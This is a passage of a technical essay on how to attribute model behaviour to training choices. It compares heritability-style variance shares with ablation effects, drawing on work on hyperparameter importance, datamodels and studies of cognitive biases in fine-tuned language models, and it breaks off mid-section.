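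Ward's definition is very broad. As she notes, a meteor strike that killed everyone would also end the disagreement about the dress. She answers that explanations can be more or less informative, and that people normally consider only changes that are serious possibilities. To apply this to training, someone has to list the changes a developer might realistically make. The definition also gives a reason for treating seed variation as noise. Ward suggests that differences are noise if no change to the variables under consideration would reduce them, so one researcher can treat differences as noise while another tries to explain them. A developer who considers only datasets and filters may have to accept the spread between seeds, while an engineer who studies initial weights may find a way to reduce it.

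### Heritability as evidence of causation

The psychologist's question that started the dispute was more about whether genes have an effect at all than about ranking causes. In *Heritability and Etiology*, Egeland (2023) argues that a heritability above zero makes it more likely that genetic differences cause some of the differences in a trait. He relies on three typical features of causal relationships: the two variables are associated, changing one would change the other, and the effect would have been different if the cause had been different. He claims that heritability estimates usually satisfy all three.

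Egeland's argument is weakest in the step from the association to the other two features. He reasons that because the variance of the trait is defined as a sum of genetic and environmental parts, changing the genetic part should change the total. But an equation that holds by definition does not show what would happen if someone changed the genes. Egeland himself describes a thought experiment by Christopher Jencks and colleagues in which a society keeps red-haired children out of school. The genes for red hair then predict lower test scores, but most people would blame the discrimination. Egeland sets such cases aside by assuming that genes and environments are not strongly correlated. With that assumption, his conclusion is reasonable and fairly modest.

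He gives five replies to the objection that heritability is local. Whether an estimate also applies to another population is an empirical question. Estimates for intelligence have been high in several countries. An association that does not generalise can still be causal where it holds. Requiring a causal claim to hold in every possible environment would rule out much of medicine, including the claim that sugar consumption causes diabetes. People can also know that something has an effect without knowing the mechanism, as with the extra chromosome that causes Down syndrome and lowers IQ.

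The evidence that heritability generalises is mixed even in Egeland's account. In the United States, the heritability of cognitive ability depends on socio-economic status, a pattern that researchers have not found in other Western countries. Still, he seems right that a local association can be causal, and this answers Lewontin's harshest conclusion, that the simple analysis of variance "has no use at all". But it doesn't justify the practical inference that Lewontin attacked. In a population that eats ordinary food, the high heritability of brain damage from phenylketonuria correctly indicates a genetic cause, but it doesn't show whether a diet would prevent the damage.

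### Adding a causal model

In *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, Qiaoying Lu and Pierrick Bourrat propose to keep the analysis of variance and supplement it with *structural causal models*. Such a model has a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of its causes. To represent an intervention, the researcher sets one variable to a chosen value, deletes the arrows that lead into it and calculates what happens to the others.

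When effects are additive and independent, heritability can be read causally, as the fraction of the variance that would disappear if everyone had the same genotype. When genes and environment interact, the reduction in variance depends on which genotype everyone has, just as it depended on the filter's setting in the modified example. Lu and Bourrat use a table of plant heights to show how much the results can differ.

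| Height | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genotype 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Genotype 2 | 27 | 20 | 13 | 20 |

If all six combinations are equally common, the total variance is 49.7, of which 25 comes from the genotype, so heritability is 50.3%. Giving every plant genotype 1 would reduce the variance by 66.4%, to 16.7, while giving every plant genotype 2 would reduce it by 34.2%, to 32.7. The heritability is the average of these two reductions and matches neither. In the 1930s, Lancelot Hogben had raised this problem with Ronald Fisher, who invented the analysis of variance. Fisher eventually replied that he thought he saw the point.

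Lu and Bourrat doubt that the average has much practical use, because anyone who removes the genetic differences has to choose one genotype. This seems right, since an average over both interventions would be useful only to someone who had to predict the result without knowing which intervention would take place.

When genes and environments are correlated, the data alone can't determine the effect of an intervention. In an example with both correlation and interaction, heritability is 41.5%. If genes influence which environment a plant ends up in, giving every plant genotype 1 would reduce the variance in height by about 62%. If the environment influences the genes, or something else influences both, the reduction would be about 61%. The difference is small here, but the measured heights are the same in every case, so a researcher has to know what causes the correlation to get the right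 figure.

Lu and Bourrat also apply their method to individual plants, with less success. A plant with genotype 2 in environment 2 has a height of 20 and would have had a height of 10 with genotype 1. They say that in this sense its genotype determines 50% of its height. The same calculation for a plant with genotype 2 in environment 3 gives −15%, since genotype 1 would have made it taller. The 10-unit difference is a valid ablation effect, but dividing it by the plant's height doesn't produce a share.

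### What carries over to training runs

Researchers who train their own models can avoid many of these problems through random assignment. If they use one coin toss to decide whether a run gets the filter and another to decide which preference dataset it gets, the two choices can be correlated only by accident. A balanced table of runs prevents even accidental correlation. Random assignment also stops a third factor, such as how careful a company is, from influencing both the choices and the behaviour, as it can when researchers compare released models, so the case of the red-haired children has no counterpart here. A total share that is clearly above zero, after allowing for noise, shows that a choice affects the score, whereas Egeland could claim only that heritability makes causation more likely.

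Researchers can lose this protection after training begins. Suppose training often fails when a particular dataset is combined with a high learning rate, and the researchers discard the failed runs. Among the remaining runs, the dataset and the learning rate are correlated again, although the original assignment was random. Lu and Bourrat do not analyse this kind of selection. Researchers can reduce the problem by reporting how often each recipe fails, as well as the scores of completed runs. If they retune the learning rate for each dataset, the diagram gains an arrow from the dataset to the learning rate, much as genes can influence the environment a plant grows in.

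Results remain local even under random assignment, which protects comparisons between the values the researchers included but leaves the results dependent on whatever they held constant. The six branches that Lu, Tang and Cavallaro trained are a rough counterpart to the phenylketonuria case. All six had the same post-training, so it accounts for none of the variation between them, but it changed their refusal rates a great deal. Post-training may still be able to change the behaviour of a set of models even if all the differences between them come from pretraining.

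Norms of reaction also cross in training. When Wang and colleagues compared two web datasets, which one did better depended on the learning rate. An experiment that assigned the datasets at random but kept the learning rate fixed could have favoured either dataset, depending on the rate chosen. Likewise, random assignment among small models would have correctly shown that filtered web text was better for them, but the result would not have applied to larger models with enough training.

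An ablation is at least as local as a variance share, because it concerns one recipe and one reference value. Northcott claims that his definition has an advantage because anyone using it has to state the alternative and the background conditions. A variance share depends on just as many details, but people can easily quote the percentage without giving them.

Random assignment also leaves interactions in place, although it makes them easier to measure. In the greenhouse example, assigning strains and greenhouses at random would reveal all four yields, but the better purchase would still depend on what the farmer already has. For training runs, it is therefore worth reporting each recipe's mean score as well as the variance shares.

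Lewontin thought norms of reaction were impossible to measure for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same genotype in a variety of environments. A developer, however, can train models on the same dataset with several learning rates, model sizes and later training stages, as far as the budget allows. A reader can then use a table of the mean scores to calculate the ablation effect between any two recipes. Given the seed variance for each recipe and an estimate of how common each recipe is in a different population, the reader can also calculate the variance shares for that population, provided someone has trained every recipe in it.

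## What happens when both measures are taken from the same runs?

Researchers have trained enough small models to build such tables for two kinds of training choice, hyperparameters and training data. For hyperparameters, they have recorded a model's performance at thousands of combinations of settings. For training data, they have trained hundreds of thousands of networks, each on a different random part of one dataset. Researchers can then compute both variance shares and ablation effects from the same runs, so any difference in ranking must come from the measures themselves. These studies measured accuracy and prediction error rather than behaviours such as refusal.

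### Surrogate models and ablation paths

Interest in hyperparameter importance grew out of automatic tuning, where software tries many settings and keeps the best. In 2014 Frank Hutter, Holger Hoos and Kevin Leyton-Brown applied functional ANOVA to tuning records. These records cover only a few of the possible combinations of settings, so they fitted a random forest to them and decomposed the variance of its predictions. The forest is a *surrogate*, a fast substitute for training runs that were not carried out. Each of its trees divides the space of settings into boxes and predicts one value per box, so averaging over all the other settings only requires summing the boxes' values, weighted by size. In van Rijn and Hutter's study, each analysis took a few seconds, while the 250,195 runs behind the analyses had taken 3,184 processor-days.

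Fawcett and Hoos described an ablation method for the same purpose in 2016. Hudson, van den Hoogen and Atzmueller (2024) explain in *Finding One's Bearings in the Hyperparameter Landscape* that the method starts from a tuned configuration and returns one setting at a time to its default, each time choosing the setting whose return hurts performance most. The result is an *ablation path*, and the drop in performance at each step is that setting's contribution.

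Following the path in the opposite direction can reverse the ranking. In the modified example, where preference dataset A makes up for a missing filter, always taking the largest available step gives these two paths.

| Direction | First step | Second step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full recipe to baseline | Replace dataset A: 8 points lower | Remove the filter: 20 points lower |
| Baseline to full recipe | Add dataset A: 28 points higher | Add the filter: no change |

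When settings interact, the path need not list them in order of their contribution, although Hudson and colleagues say that it does. On the way down, the dataset comes first and contributes 8 points, while the filter comes second and contributes 20. In the other direction, the filter contributes nothing.

Hudson and colleagues also note that an ablation path contains no information about settings far from both the default and tuned values. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) adds that ablation lacks a solid theoretical basis for comparing importance across datasets. This criticism seems fair, since each dataset has its own tuned configuration and therefore its own path. The same paper criticises functional ANOVA for not showing whether to raise or lower a setting.

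### Fixing one setting and tuning the rest

Van Rijn and Hutter tested whether the variance ranking agrees with a more intuitive idea of importance, the accuracy a developer loses by leaving a setting untuned. They first fixed one setting at a default value and tuned the others. In several preliminary experiments this made a very important setting look unimportant, because the default happened to be good. They therefore fixed each numerical setting at each of ten values spread evenly over its range. For each value, they tuned all the other settings by random search and recorded the best accuracy. The lower the average of these ten results, the more important the setting.

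This check largely confirmed the variance rankings. For support vector machines, which classify data by drawing a boundary between classes, the gamma setting ranked first and the complexity setting second under both methods. Gamma controls how local the boundary is, and complexity controls how closely it fits the training data. For random forests, which here are the models under study rather than surrogates, the most important settings were the minimum number of examples in a leaf and the fraction of input features considered at each split. For AdaBoost, which combines many small decision trees, they were tree depth and the learning rate. The method of filling in missing values hardly mattered for any of the three.

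The agreement is less surprising because averaging over evenly spaced values is much like drawing a reference value at random from the uniform population that functional ANOVA uses, and with a random reference value, ablation effects and total shares measure nearly the same thing. The check still differs usefully from a variance decomposition because the researchers tuned the other settings each time. They therefore compared the best result available at each value, whereas functional ANOVA averages over good and bad combinations. The leading settings were still the same under both methods.

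In random forests, the minimum leaf size had the largest variance share, but it rarely needs tuning because small values nearly always work best and the usual default is good. Its large share comes from the larger values in the range, which most developers would have no reason to use.

### A complete table of settings

Klein and Hutter (2019), in *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization*, avoided surrogates by training every combination of nine settings for a small network with two hidden layers. This gave 62,208 configurations, and they trained each with four seeds on four datasets, for a total of nearly a million runs. They discuss in most detail the results from a protein structure dataset, where the network predicts a number and is scored by mean squared error.

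Across all configurations, the initial learning rate had the largest variance share, but the shares of individual settings and of pairs of settings were all very small. Most configurations had moderate errors. A few had errors orders of magnitude above the average, and these occurred only when several settings took particular values together.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Three settings each have ten possible values, one of them bad. A run fails only when all three take their bad value, and failure raises the error by 100 units. A fourth setting has two values, each used in half the runs, and switching between them always changes the error by 1 unit. Only one run in a thousand fails, but the failures produce nearly 98% of the variance in error.

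| | Variance share | Total share | Effect of changing it in a typical run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the three settings that can cause failure | 0.9% | 88% | None |
| Fourth setting | 2.4% | 2.4% | 1 unit |

No setting appears to matter much by its variance share, and only the first three appear to matter by their total shares. Avoiding failed runs requires the total shares, but the fourth setting is the one to change to improve a run that already works. Klein and Hutter calculated shares only for single settings and pairs because they considered interactions between larger groups infeasible to compute. With a complete table, however, one can calculate total shares without computing each interaction separately.

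Klein and Hutter then repeated the analysis on the best 10% and the best 1% of configurations, and other settings became important too. The shares again depend on the population of runs, since leaving out the bad ones removes most of the cases where a poor learning rate did damage. Selecting the best runs probably also makes the settings correlated, as discarding failed runs does, so the new shares are harder to interpret.

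They also took the best configuration and changed one setting at a time, which is an ordinary ablation with a nearby reference value.

| Setting | Change | Increase in test error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation function, layer 1 | ReLU to tanh | 39.9% |
| Activation function, layer 2 | ReLU to tanh | 33.5% |
| Dropout, layer 1 | 0 to 0.3 | 7.1% |
| Dropout, layer 2 | 0.3 to 0 | 5.9% |
| Learning-rate schedule | Cosine to constant | 5.3% |
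| Dropout, layer 2 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 4.8% |
| Size of layer 1 | 512 to 256 units | 2.9% |
| Size of layer 2 | 512 to 256 units | 2.3% |
| Initial learning rate | 0.0005 to 0.001 | 0.7% |
| Batch size | 8 to 16 | 0.4% |

(The activation function determines how a unit responds to its input, dropout switches off a random fraction of units during training, and the batch size is the number of examples used for each weight adjustment.)

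The initial learning rate ranks first of the nine settings by variance share but eighth by ablation. The reference value explains at least part of the drop. The ablation only doubled the learning rate, while the full table includes a rate 200 times as high as the best one. An ablation to that highest rate would very likely have had a much larger effect. The activation functions have only two values, so any change to them is as large as it can be. It makes little sense to treat a switch between two functions and one small step in learning rate as equal changes, although a developer choosing between neighbouring values does face this comparison.

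The smallest effects in the table are also uncertain. Each error is an average over four seeds, and the noise between seeds varied across configurations. Klein and Hutter chose the starting point because it had the lowest test error of all 62,208 configurations, so its measured error was probably a little low by chance, and any change to the configuration would tend to look slightly harmful. Chance could explain an increase of 0.4%, but is very unlikely to explain one of 40%.

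The results on the other datasets suggest that both rankings are useful. The best configuration on each of the four datasets had an initial learning rate of 0.0005, so a developer could use the same value for all of them. The best activation function for the first layer was ReLU on two datasets and tanh on the other two. Over its whole range, the learning rate can reduce performance more than the activation function can, but the activation function needs more attention when the data changes.

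### Sensitivity and the benefit of tuning

In *HyperSHAP*, Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) put several ideas of importance into one framework by defining each as a *game*. A game here is a rule that gives a number to every subset of the settings, with all other settings kept at their default values.

| Game | Number given to a subset of settings |
| --- | --- |
| Ablation | Performance when the subset has its tuned values |
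| Sensitivity | Variance in performance when the subset varies at random |
| Tunability | Best performance that tuning the subset can reach |

The Shapley value then divides the result among the individual settings. This division doesn't depend on the direction of a path, because the ablation game covers every subset. In the modified example, the filter gets 10 points and dataset A gets 18, which are their averages over the two possible orders.

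Wever and colleagues use a simple example to show that sensitivity and tunability can disagree. There are two settings, and performance rises by one unit for each that is right. The first has two possible values and the second has more, say ten, but only one value of each is right. If all values are equally likely, the scores are as follows.

| | Setting with two values | Setting with ten values |
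| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Tunability, if both defaults are wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Tunability, if both defaults are right | 0 | 0 |

If both defaults are wrong, an ablation between the default and the best configuration also gives 1 for each setting. The sensitivities differ because of the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 × 0.5 for the first setting and 0.1 × 0.9 for the second. Adding more wrong values to the second setting's range would lower its sensitivity further without changing what a developer gains by setting it correctly. Sensitivity also stays the same when the defaults are already the best values and tuning has no benefit.

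They also object that sensitivity can fall when more settings join the subset, although tuning more settings can never lower the best achievable performance. This problem comes from their version of the game, which holds the other settings at their defaults, and not from variance shares in general. Functional ANOVA averages over the other settings instead, and if the settings are independent, the variance explained by a group can't fall when the group grows. The two versions agree in the example above only because its effects are additive.

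Counterfactual measures can also disagree with one another. Wever and colleagues analysed tuning results for a transformer language model. In the ablation game, most of the improvement from the default to one tuned configuration came from the initial learning rate. In the tunability game, the learning rate and the optimizer's momentum (how much each weight adjustment carries over into the next) were equally important, with a negative interaction between them. Tuning either could have given a similar improvement, and the tuning software happened to rely on the learning rate. The ablation correctly describes how this configuration improved on the default, but it would mislead a developer into thinking that momentum wasn't worth tuning.

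To compare their measures with functional ANOVA, they picked the two most important settings according to each method and tuned only those two. On the two datasets whose results appear in the main text, the settings chosen by tunability gave the best performance, followed by those chosen by their sensitivity game and then those chosen by functional ANOVA, so the methods must have selected different settings. The sensitivity game may have done better than functional ANOVA because its Shapley values include part of each interaction, while the functional ANOVA ranking used only the effects of single settings. The test somewhat favours tunability because both measure the improvement available from tuning a few settings, which is the right criterion for a developer with a small tuning budget.

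### Removing training examples at random

A dataset can be treated as thousands of training choices, each about whether to include one example. *MAGIC* (2025) describes the aim of this kind of research as predicting a model's output directly from the choice of training data. In *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas, Park and colleagues did this for image classifiers, mainly on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes.

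They began by drawing a random half of the training images, training a network on it from scratch and recording its output on every test image. The output was the margin, the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class, so a negative margin means a mistake. They repeated this 300,000 times with new random halves. Each run took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, and a machine with eight of them could train 40,000 networks a day. Then, for each test image, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the margin from a list of which training images were present. This regression is a *datamodel*:

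predicted margin = *θ*₀ + Σ *θ*ⱼ*I*ⱼ,

where *I*ⱼ is 1 if training image *j* was present and 0 if not. The datamodel uses no information about what the images show.

The coefficients are average ablation effects. Suppose each image is present with probability *α*, independently of the others. With unlimited runs and ordinary least squares, the coefficient of image *j* is

*θ*ⱼ = E[*Y* | *j* present] − E[*Y* | *j* absent],

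which is the effect of adding image *j*, averaged over the seeds and over everything else that might be in the training set. Ilyas and colleagues drew subsets of a fixed size, so when one image is absent another takes its place. Strictly, the difference between the two averages therefore compares image *j* with a typical other image, and the reference value is a replacement instead of a deletion.

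The same regression is a variance decomposition. The predictions have a variance of

*α*(1 − *α*) Σ *θ*ⱼ²,

and each term of this sum, divided by the variance of the margin, is the variance share of one training image. The rest of the variance comes from interactions between images and from the seed. Because every image is present equally often, ranking the images by variance share gives the same order as ranking them by the size of their average ablation effect. The experiment guarantees this agreement through its design, whatever the network learns.

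Estimating the coefficients is difficult because each one is tiny compared with the noise. If *α* is one half, effects are additive and the seed has a variance of *σ*², then comparing the runs with and without image *j* gives an estimate whose variance is about

(Σ *θ*ₖ² + 4*σ*²) / *M*,

where *M* is the number of runs and the sum covers the other images. Both the seed and the rest of the data act as noise. If an image changes the margin by 0.01 and the seed has a standard deviation of 0.5, then even after 10,000 runs the standard error is at least as large as the effect. Ilyas and colleagues reduced this problem with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, on the assumption that few training images matter for any one test image. Without the penalty, 300,000 runs gave worse predictions than 10,000 runs with a well-chosen one. The penalty also shrinks the remaining coefficients, so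 they are only approximate averages.

The datamodels predicted new runs well. Ilyas and colleagues drew new random halves, trained 100 networks on each to average out the seed, and compared the mean margins with the predictions. The correlation was above 0.99. Some of this correlation must arise because the figure pools many test images, and some images are easier than others whatever the training set. But the relationship also held for the individual test images they show, which suggests that interactions between training images contribute little to the expected margin when the subsets are random.

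### From random halves to particular deletions

A datamodel describes the average effect of an image across random halves of the data. A developer is more likely to ask what would happen if particular images were missing from the full dataset, which would be a different training set from any of those halves. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether datamodels could predict such effects by deleting between 10 and 1,280 images from the full training set and retraining. They chose the images in several ways, such as taking those with the largest or most negative coefficients for a given test image. They predicted the effect of each deletion by adding up the deleted images' coefficients. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for a dataset of satellite photographs.

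This is the strongest evidence in these studies that effects averaged over a population can predict the results of ablations of a single recipe. A high correlation shows that the predicted effects rise and fall with the actual ones, but not that they are the right size. The deletions also range from trivial to drastic, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than if they were similarly important.

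The choice of *α* affects which training images appear important. When Ilyas and colleagues used random tenths of the data instead of random halves, different training images ranked as most important for some test images. In one case, the datamodel based on tenths identified a set of near-duplicates of the test image that the one based on halves missed. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that smaller subsets reveal relationships that depend on larger groups of images.

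Redundancy can explain this. If any one of ten near-duplicates is enough to raise the margin by a full unit, adding one makes a difference only when the other nine are absent.

| Fraction of the data in each run | Chance that the other nine are absent | Average effect of one duplicate | Predicted effect of deleting all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 39% | 0.39 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.02 |
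| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Deleting all ten from the full dataset lowers the margin by 1. The estimate from tenths is almost four times this effect, the estimate from halves is one-fiftieth of it, and deleting one image at a time from the full dataset shows no effect. This is consistent with Ilyas and colleagues' finding that each value of *α* worked better for some kinds of deletion than for others.

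For about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, Ilyas and colleagues could make the network misclassify the image on average by deleting roughly 0.4% of the training set, which they chose with the help of the datamodel. When they gave training images wrong labels instead of deleting them, 35 images were enough. Yao and colleagues found a similar difference between deleting datives and reversing them.

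### Effects on the spread between seeds

A datamodel predicts the average margin, so it leaves out any effect of the data on how much results vary between seeds. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) include this effect in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* by treating each training run as one draw from the distribution of models that a dataset can produce. They measure an example's influence by how much that distribution changes when the example is removed. They can measure the change in the mean, which corresponds to the seed-averaged ablation effect, or the change in the variance. They can also use the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

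Different examples can score highest on the two measures. In a small regression task with one input variable, removing example 30 shifted the average prediction at a test point the most. Removing example 31 shifted the average only modestly, but it made the predictions vary much more between runs and produced the largest Wasserstein distance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found similarly that in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the examples whose removal would most reduce the variance between runs were not those whose removal would most change the mean. They confirmed the predicted changes by retraining.

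In the terms used here, an example that changes the variance between seeds interacts with the seed. A developer who compared only average scores would miss this effect, which could matter a great deal to someone who can afford only one large run and wants a predictable result. This variance is narrower in scope than the variance in a variance decomposition, because it covers only different seeds of one recipe.

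Even the Wasserstein distance can miss interactions with the seed. For a single score, it pairs the runs with and without the example in order of rank. The distance is therefore 20 points both for a choice that adds 20 points with every seed and for one that adds 40 points with half the seeds, if both produce the same two distributions of scores, as in the earlier table. Pairing by rank also gives the lowest possible value of counterfactual heritability in the bounds of Lei and colleagues.

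Influence functions estimate, from a trained model and without retraining, how its output would change if one example counted for less. Other researchers had found that these estimates poorly predict the results of leaving out one example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use their approach to argue that the retraining results are too noisy, because one example among thousands shifts the distribution only slightly while the seed changes each run a lot. With enough runs to estimate the distribution, common attribution methods could approximate it well. This argument is convincing for single examples, and it applies equally to a developer who retrains once without a small dataset and treats the difference as the dataset's effect.

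*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) recommends separating the quantity researchers want to know from the method that approximates it. It cites work by Bae and colleagues in which practical influence-function calculations tracked a different quantity from the effect of retraining without an example. It also considers learners whose behaviour affects the data they see later, such as a language model trained on its own answers in reinforcement learning. Removing an early example then changes the later data too, so an ablation that replays the recorded data measures only part of the effect.

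### How often the rankings differed

These studies are too few to show how often the two measures agree, and most of them report only partial rankings. When van Rijn and Hutter averaged over many reference values, the leading hyperparameters matched for all the classifiers they checked. With a single reference value, the rankings often differed. In van Rijn and Hutter's preliminary runs, a good default made important settings look unimportant, and in Klein and Hutter's table, the learning rate fell from first place to eighth. Wever and colleagues found differences large enough to change which two settings a developer should tune.

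For training examples, ranking by variance share gives the same order as ranking by average effect because every example is present equally often. The measures can still disagree when a developer deletes examples from the full dataset, mainly where several examples are redundant, but on CIFAR-10 the average effects predicted the results of most such deletions well. Disagreement is more likely for hyperparameters, because their ranges include values that ruin a run, their defaults are often already good, and some have more possible values than others. Choices such as a data filter or a preference dataset are probably more like hyperparameters than training examples, since there are few of them and developers use some options far more often than others.

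## What have repeated runs of language models shown?

Klein and Hutter trained small networks at every combination of their settings, but nobody has done this with a large language model. Experiments on language models usually vary two or three things and repeat each combination a few times. Itzhak and colleagues compared pretraining with fine-tuning data in such an experiment, and concluded that cognitive biases in language models come mainly from pretraining. They published the scores of every run, and a variance decomposition of those scores only partly supports their conclusion.

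### Swapping instruction datasets

The experiment starts from two base models, OLMo with 7 billion weights and T5 with 11 billion. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a dataset of conversations between users and assistants. T5's developers had used Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks written as single instructions. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on each dataset with three seeds, producing 12 new models. To save compute, they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2.

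They measured 32 biases in each model. An existing benchmark covered 30 of them, with 1,000 test cases each. One of these biases is the framing effect, in which a model prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. They added the certainty effect (preferring a sure outcome to a more valuable uncertain one) and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true) because OLMo and T5 had shown opposite tendencies on them.

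Each model's 32 scores place it at a point in a 32-dimensional space. Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models first by base model and then by instruction dataset, and measured how well each grouping fitted. The silhouette score compares a model's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. It is zero when the two distances are equal and at most 1. The Calinski-Harabasz index compares the spread between groups with the spread inside them.

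| Models grouped by | Silhouette | Calinski-Harabasz | Share of variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.104 | 2.753 | 19% |
| Instruction dataset | 0.028 | 1.651 | 12% |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 1.069 | 8% |

The last column does not come from the paper but follows from the index by arithmetic. For two groups and *n* models, the index is CH = *B*(*n* − 2)/*W*, where *B* is the sum of squares between the groups and *W* the sum of squares inside them. The fraction of the variance that lies between the groups is therefore

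*B*/(*B* + *W*) = CH/(CH + *n* − 2).

Itzhak and colleagues don't state *n* for this calculation, but it must be 14, counting the 12 new models and the two that the original developers had fine-tuned. Recalculating the index from the published scores gives 2.77 and 1.63 with all 14 models, which is close to the reported values, but 2.43 and 1.55 with only the 12 new ones.

Random labels on 14 models would explain about one thirteenth (8%) of the variance. The base model explains 19%, which is 11 percentage points more than random labels would, and the instruction dataset explains 4 points more than random labels would. In a test that shuffled the labels 100 times, grouping by base model was statistically significant and grouping by instruction dataset was not. These results support ranking the base model above the instruction dataset, but 19% is a small share of the variance for the main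 source of a behaviour.

### Dividing the variance in the bias scores

The 12 new models form a balanced design, so the usual analysis of variance works without further assumptions. Adding up the sums of squares for all 32 biases gives 20% for the base model, 13% for the instruction dataset, 11% for their interaction and 56% for the seed. With only three runs per combination, chance inflates the first three figures. Subtracting the seed's expected contribution from each, as described earlier, gives the shares in this table. These shares are also calculated from the published scores, with negative estimates for single biases set to zero.

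| Score | Base model | Instruction dataset | Interaction | Seed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 32 biases together | 12% | 6% | 4% | 78% |
| Belief bias | 79% | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Framing effect | 62% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Halo effect | 39% | 1% | 36% | 24% |
| Loss aversion | 0% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Status-quo bias | 5% | 8% | 0% | 87% |

The seed is the largest source of variance for 28 of the 32 biases. Status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, is an extreme case. OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 with the three seeds, on a scale from −1 to 1. A developer who had trained only the third model would have reported the opposite tendency from one who had trained either of the others. Five biases with swings of this kind account for 59% of the total seed variance.

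Itzhak and colleagues describe the effect of the seed as mild, partly because they average over seeds before looking for patterns. With seed variance excluded, the base model accounts for a little over half of the remaining variance, which fits their ranking. But this doesn't show that a strong status-quo bias in one released model comes from its pretraining.

Individual biases also differ in whether the base model or the instruction dataset matters more. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, depended on the instruction dataset and hardly at all on the base model. Both base models scored clearly above zero with Tulu-2 and slightly below zero with Flan. For the halo effect, where one good trait influences the whole judgement, switching from Tulu-2 to Flan lowered OLMo's average score by 0.19 and raised T5's by 0.11. Each of these results is uncertain because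 each combination of model and dataset had only three seeds, and with 32 biases some will look clear-cut by chance.

The base model's lead also depends on which biases the total includes. The experiment included belief bias and the certainty effect because OLMo and T5 differed on them. Without these two, the base model's share is 9%, close to the instruction dataset's 7%, while the interaction accounts for 4% and the seed for 80%. A finer analysis by Itzhak and colleagues, which scores each of 200 scenarios per bias separately, also leaves out these two biases but favours the base model more. Its indices convert to 14% for the base model and 11% for the instruction dataset, compared with 8% for random labels.

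### What "pretraining" covers

The label "pretraining" covers every difference between OLMo and T5, including their architecture, size, data and fine-tuning settings. Itzhak and colleagues kept each developer's original settings, so they fine-tuned the OLMo models for about 5,500 steps on batches of 128 examples, and the T5 models for about 16,000 steps on batches of 64. The experiment therefore can't show whether the pretraining text contributed to the 12%.

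The comparison includes only two instruction datasets, and neither targets any of these biases. LoRA may also limit how much fine-tuning can change a model. The two versions that the original developers fully fine-tuned sometimes had much stronger biases than the LoRA runs. Flan-T5, for example, has a status-quo score of 0.86, compared with an average of 0.19 for the three LoRA runs on the same data. Across all the biases, the LoRA runs' average scores correlated at 0.49 with those of the developers' version of OLMo and at 0.59 with those of Flan-T5. A wider choice of datasets, or full fine-tuning, could well have given the instruction data a larger share.

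Removing fine-tuning altogether changes belief bias more than swapping the fine-tuning datasets does. The base models scored close to zero, 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. Fine-tuning with LoRA on their original datasets moved the averages to −0.20 for OLMo and 0.10 for T5, and swapping the datasets then changed these by 0.03 and 0.02. In this sense fine-tuning produces the bias, although the base model determines its direction and the choice of dataset hardly matters. The instruction dataset's share of the variance is zero because all 12 models had some kind of fine-tuning.

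Part of this ablation effect may be an artefact. Before fine-tuning, OLMo answered 28.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and T5 answered 23.0%. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that guesses will have bias scores near zero whatever it learned in pretraining, because its answers barely depend on the prompt. Itzhak and colleagues similarly distinguish a *latent* bias, which a model acquires in pretraining, from the *observed* bias that fine-tuning brings out. In their causal diagram, the seed affects only the observed bias, but the experiment does not test this assumption.

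The researchers repeated the comparison on six models that other groups had released. Each was built from Llama 2 or Mistral, base models with 7 billion weights each, and fully fine-tuned on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots. Grouping by base model again fitted better, with an index of 1.660 against 1.056 for instruction data and 1.017 for random labels. With six models, these convert to 29%, 21% and 20% of the variance, and chance alone would give 20%. This comparison is fairer than the first because the two base models are closer in size than OLMo and T5. The replication agrees with the first result but adds little certainty, because there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect grouping has a one-in-ten probability of arising by chance.

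### Seeds in pretraining and in fine-tuning

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, compared pretraining runs of the same model rather than different base models. They used BERT, an early language model whose largest version has about 340 million weights. They pretrained five sizes of BERT with ten seeds each and fine-tuned every resulting model five times on each of three tasks, which gave 50 runs per size and task.

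In the task they analyse most closely, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Let *c* be 1 if a run answers a given question correctly and 0 if not, let *P* be the pretraining seed and *F* the fine-tuning seed. The average error on that question is then the sum of three parts:

squared bias = (1 − E[*c*])²

pretraining variance = Var_P(E_F[*c*])

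fine-tuning variance = E_P[Var_F(*c*)].

"Bias" here has its statistical meaning of how wrong the average answer is, not framing or anchoring. The two variances come from the law of total variance, and the second includes any interaction between the two seeds. An appendix adds a fourth part for the variance between checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at several points late in fine-tuning. The table gives averages over all questions, and its last column is calculated from the two before it.

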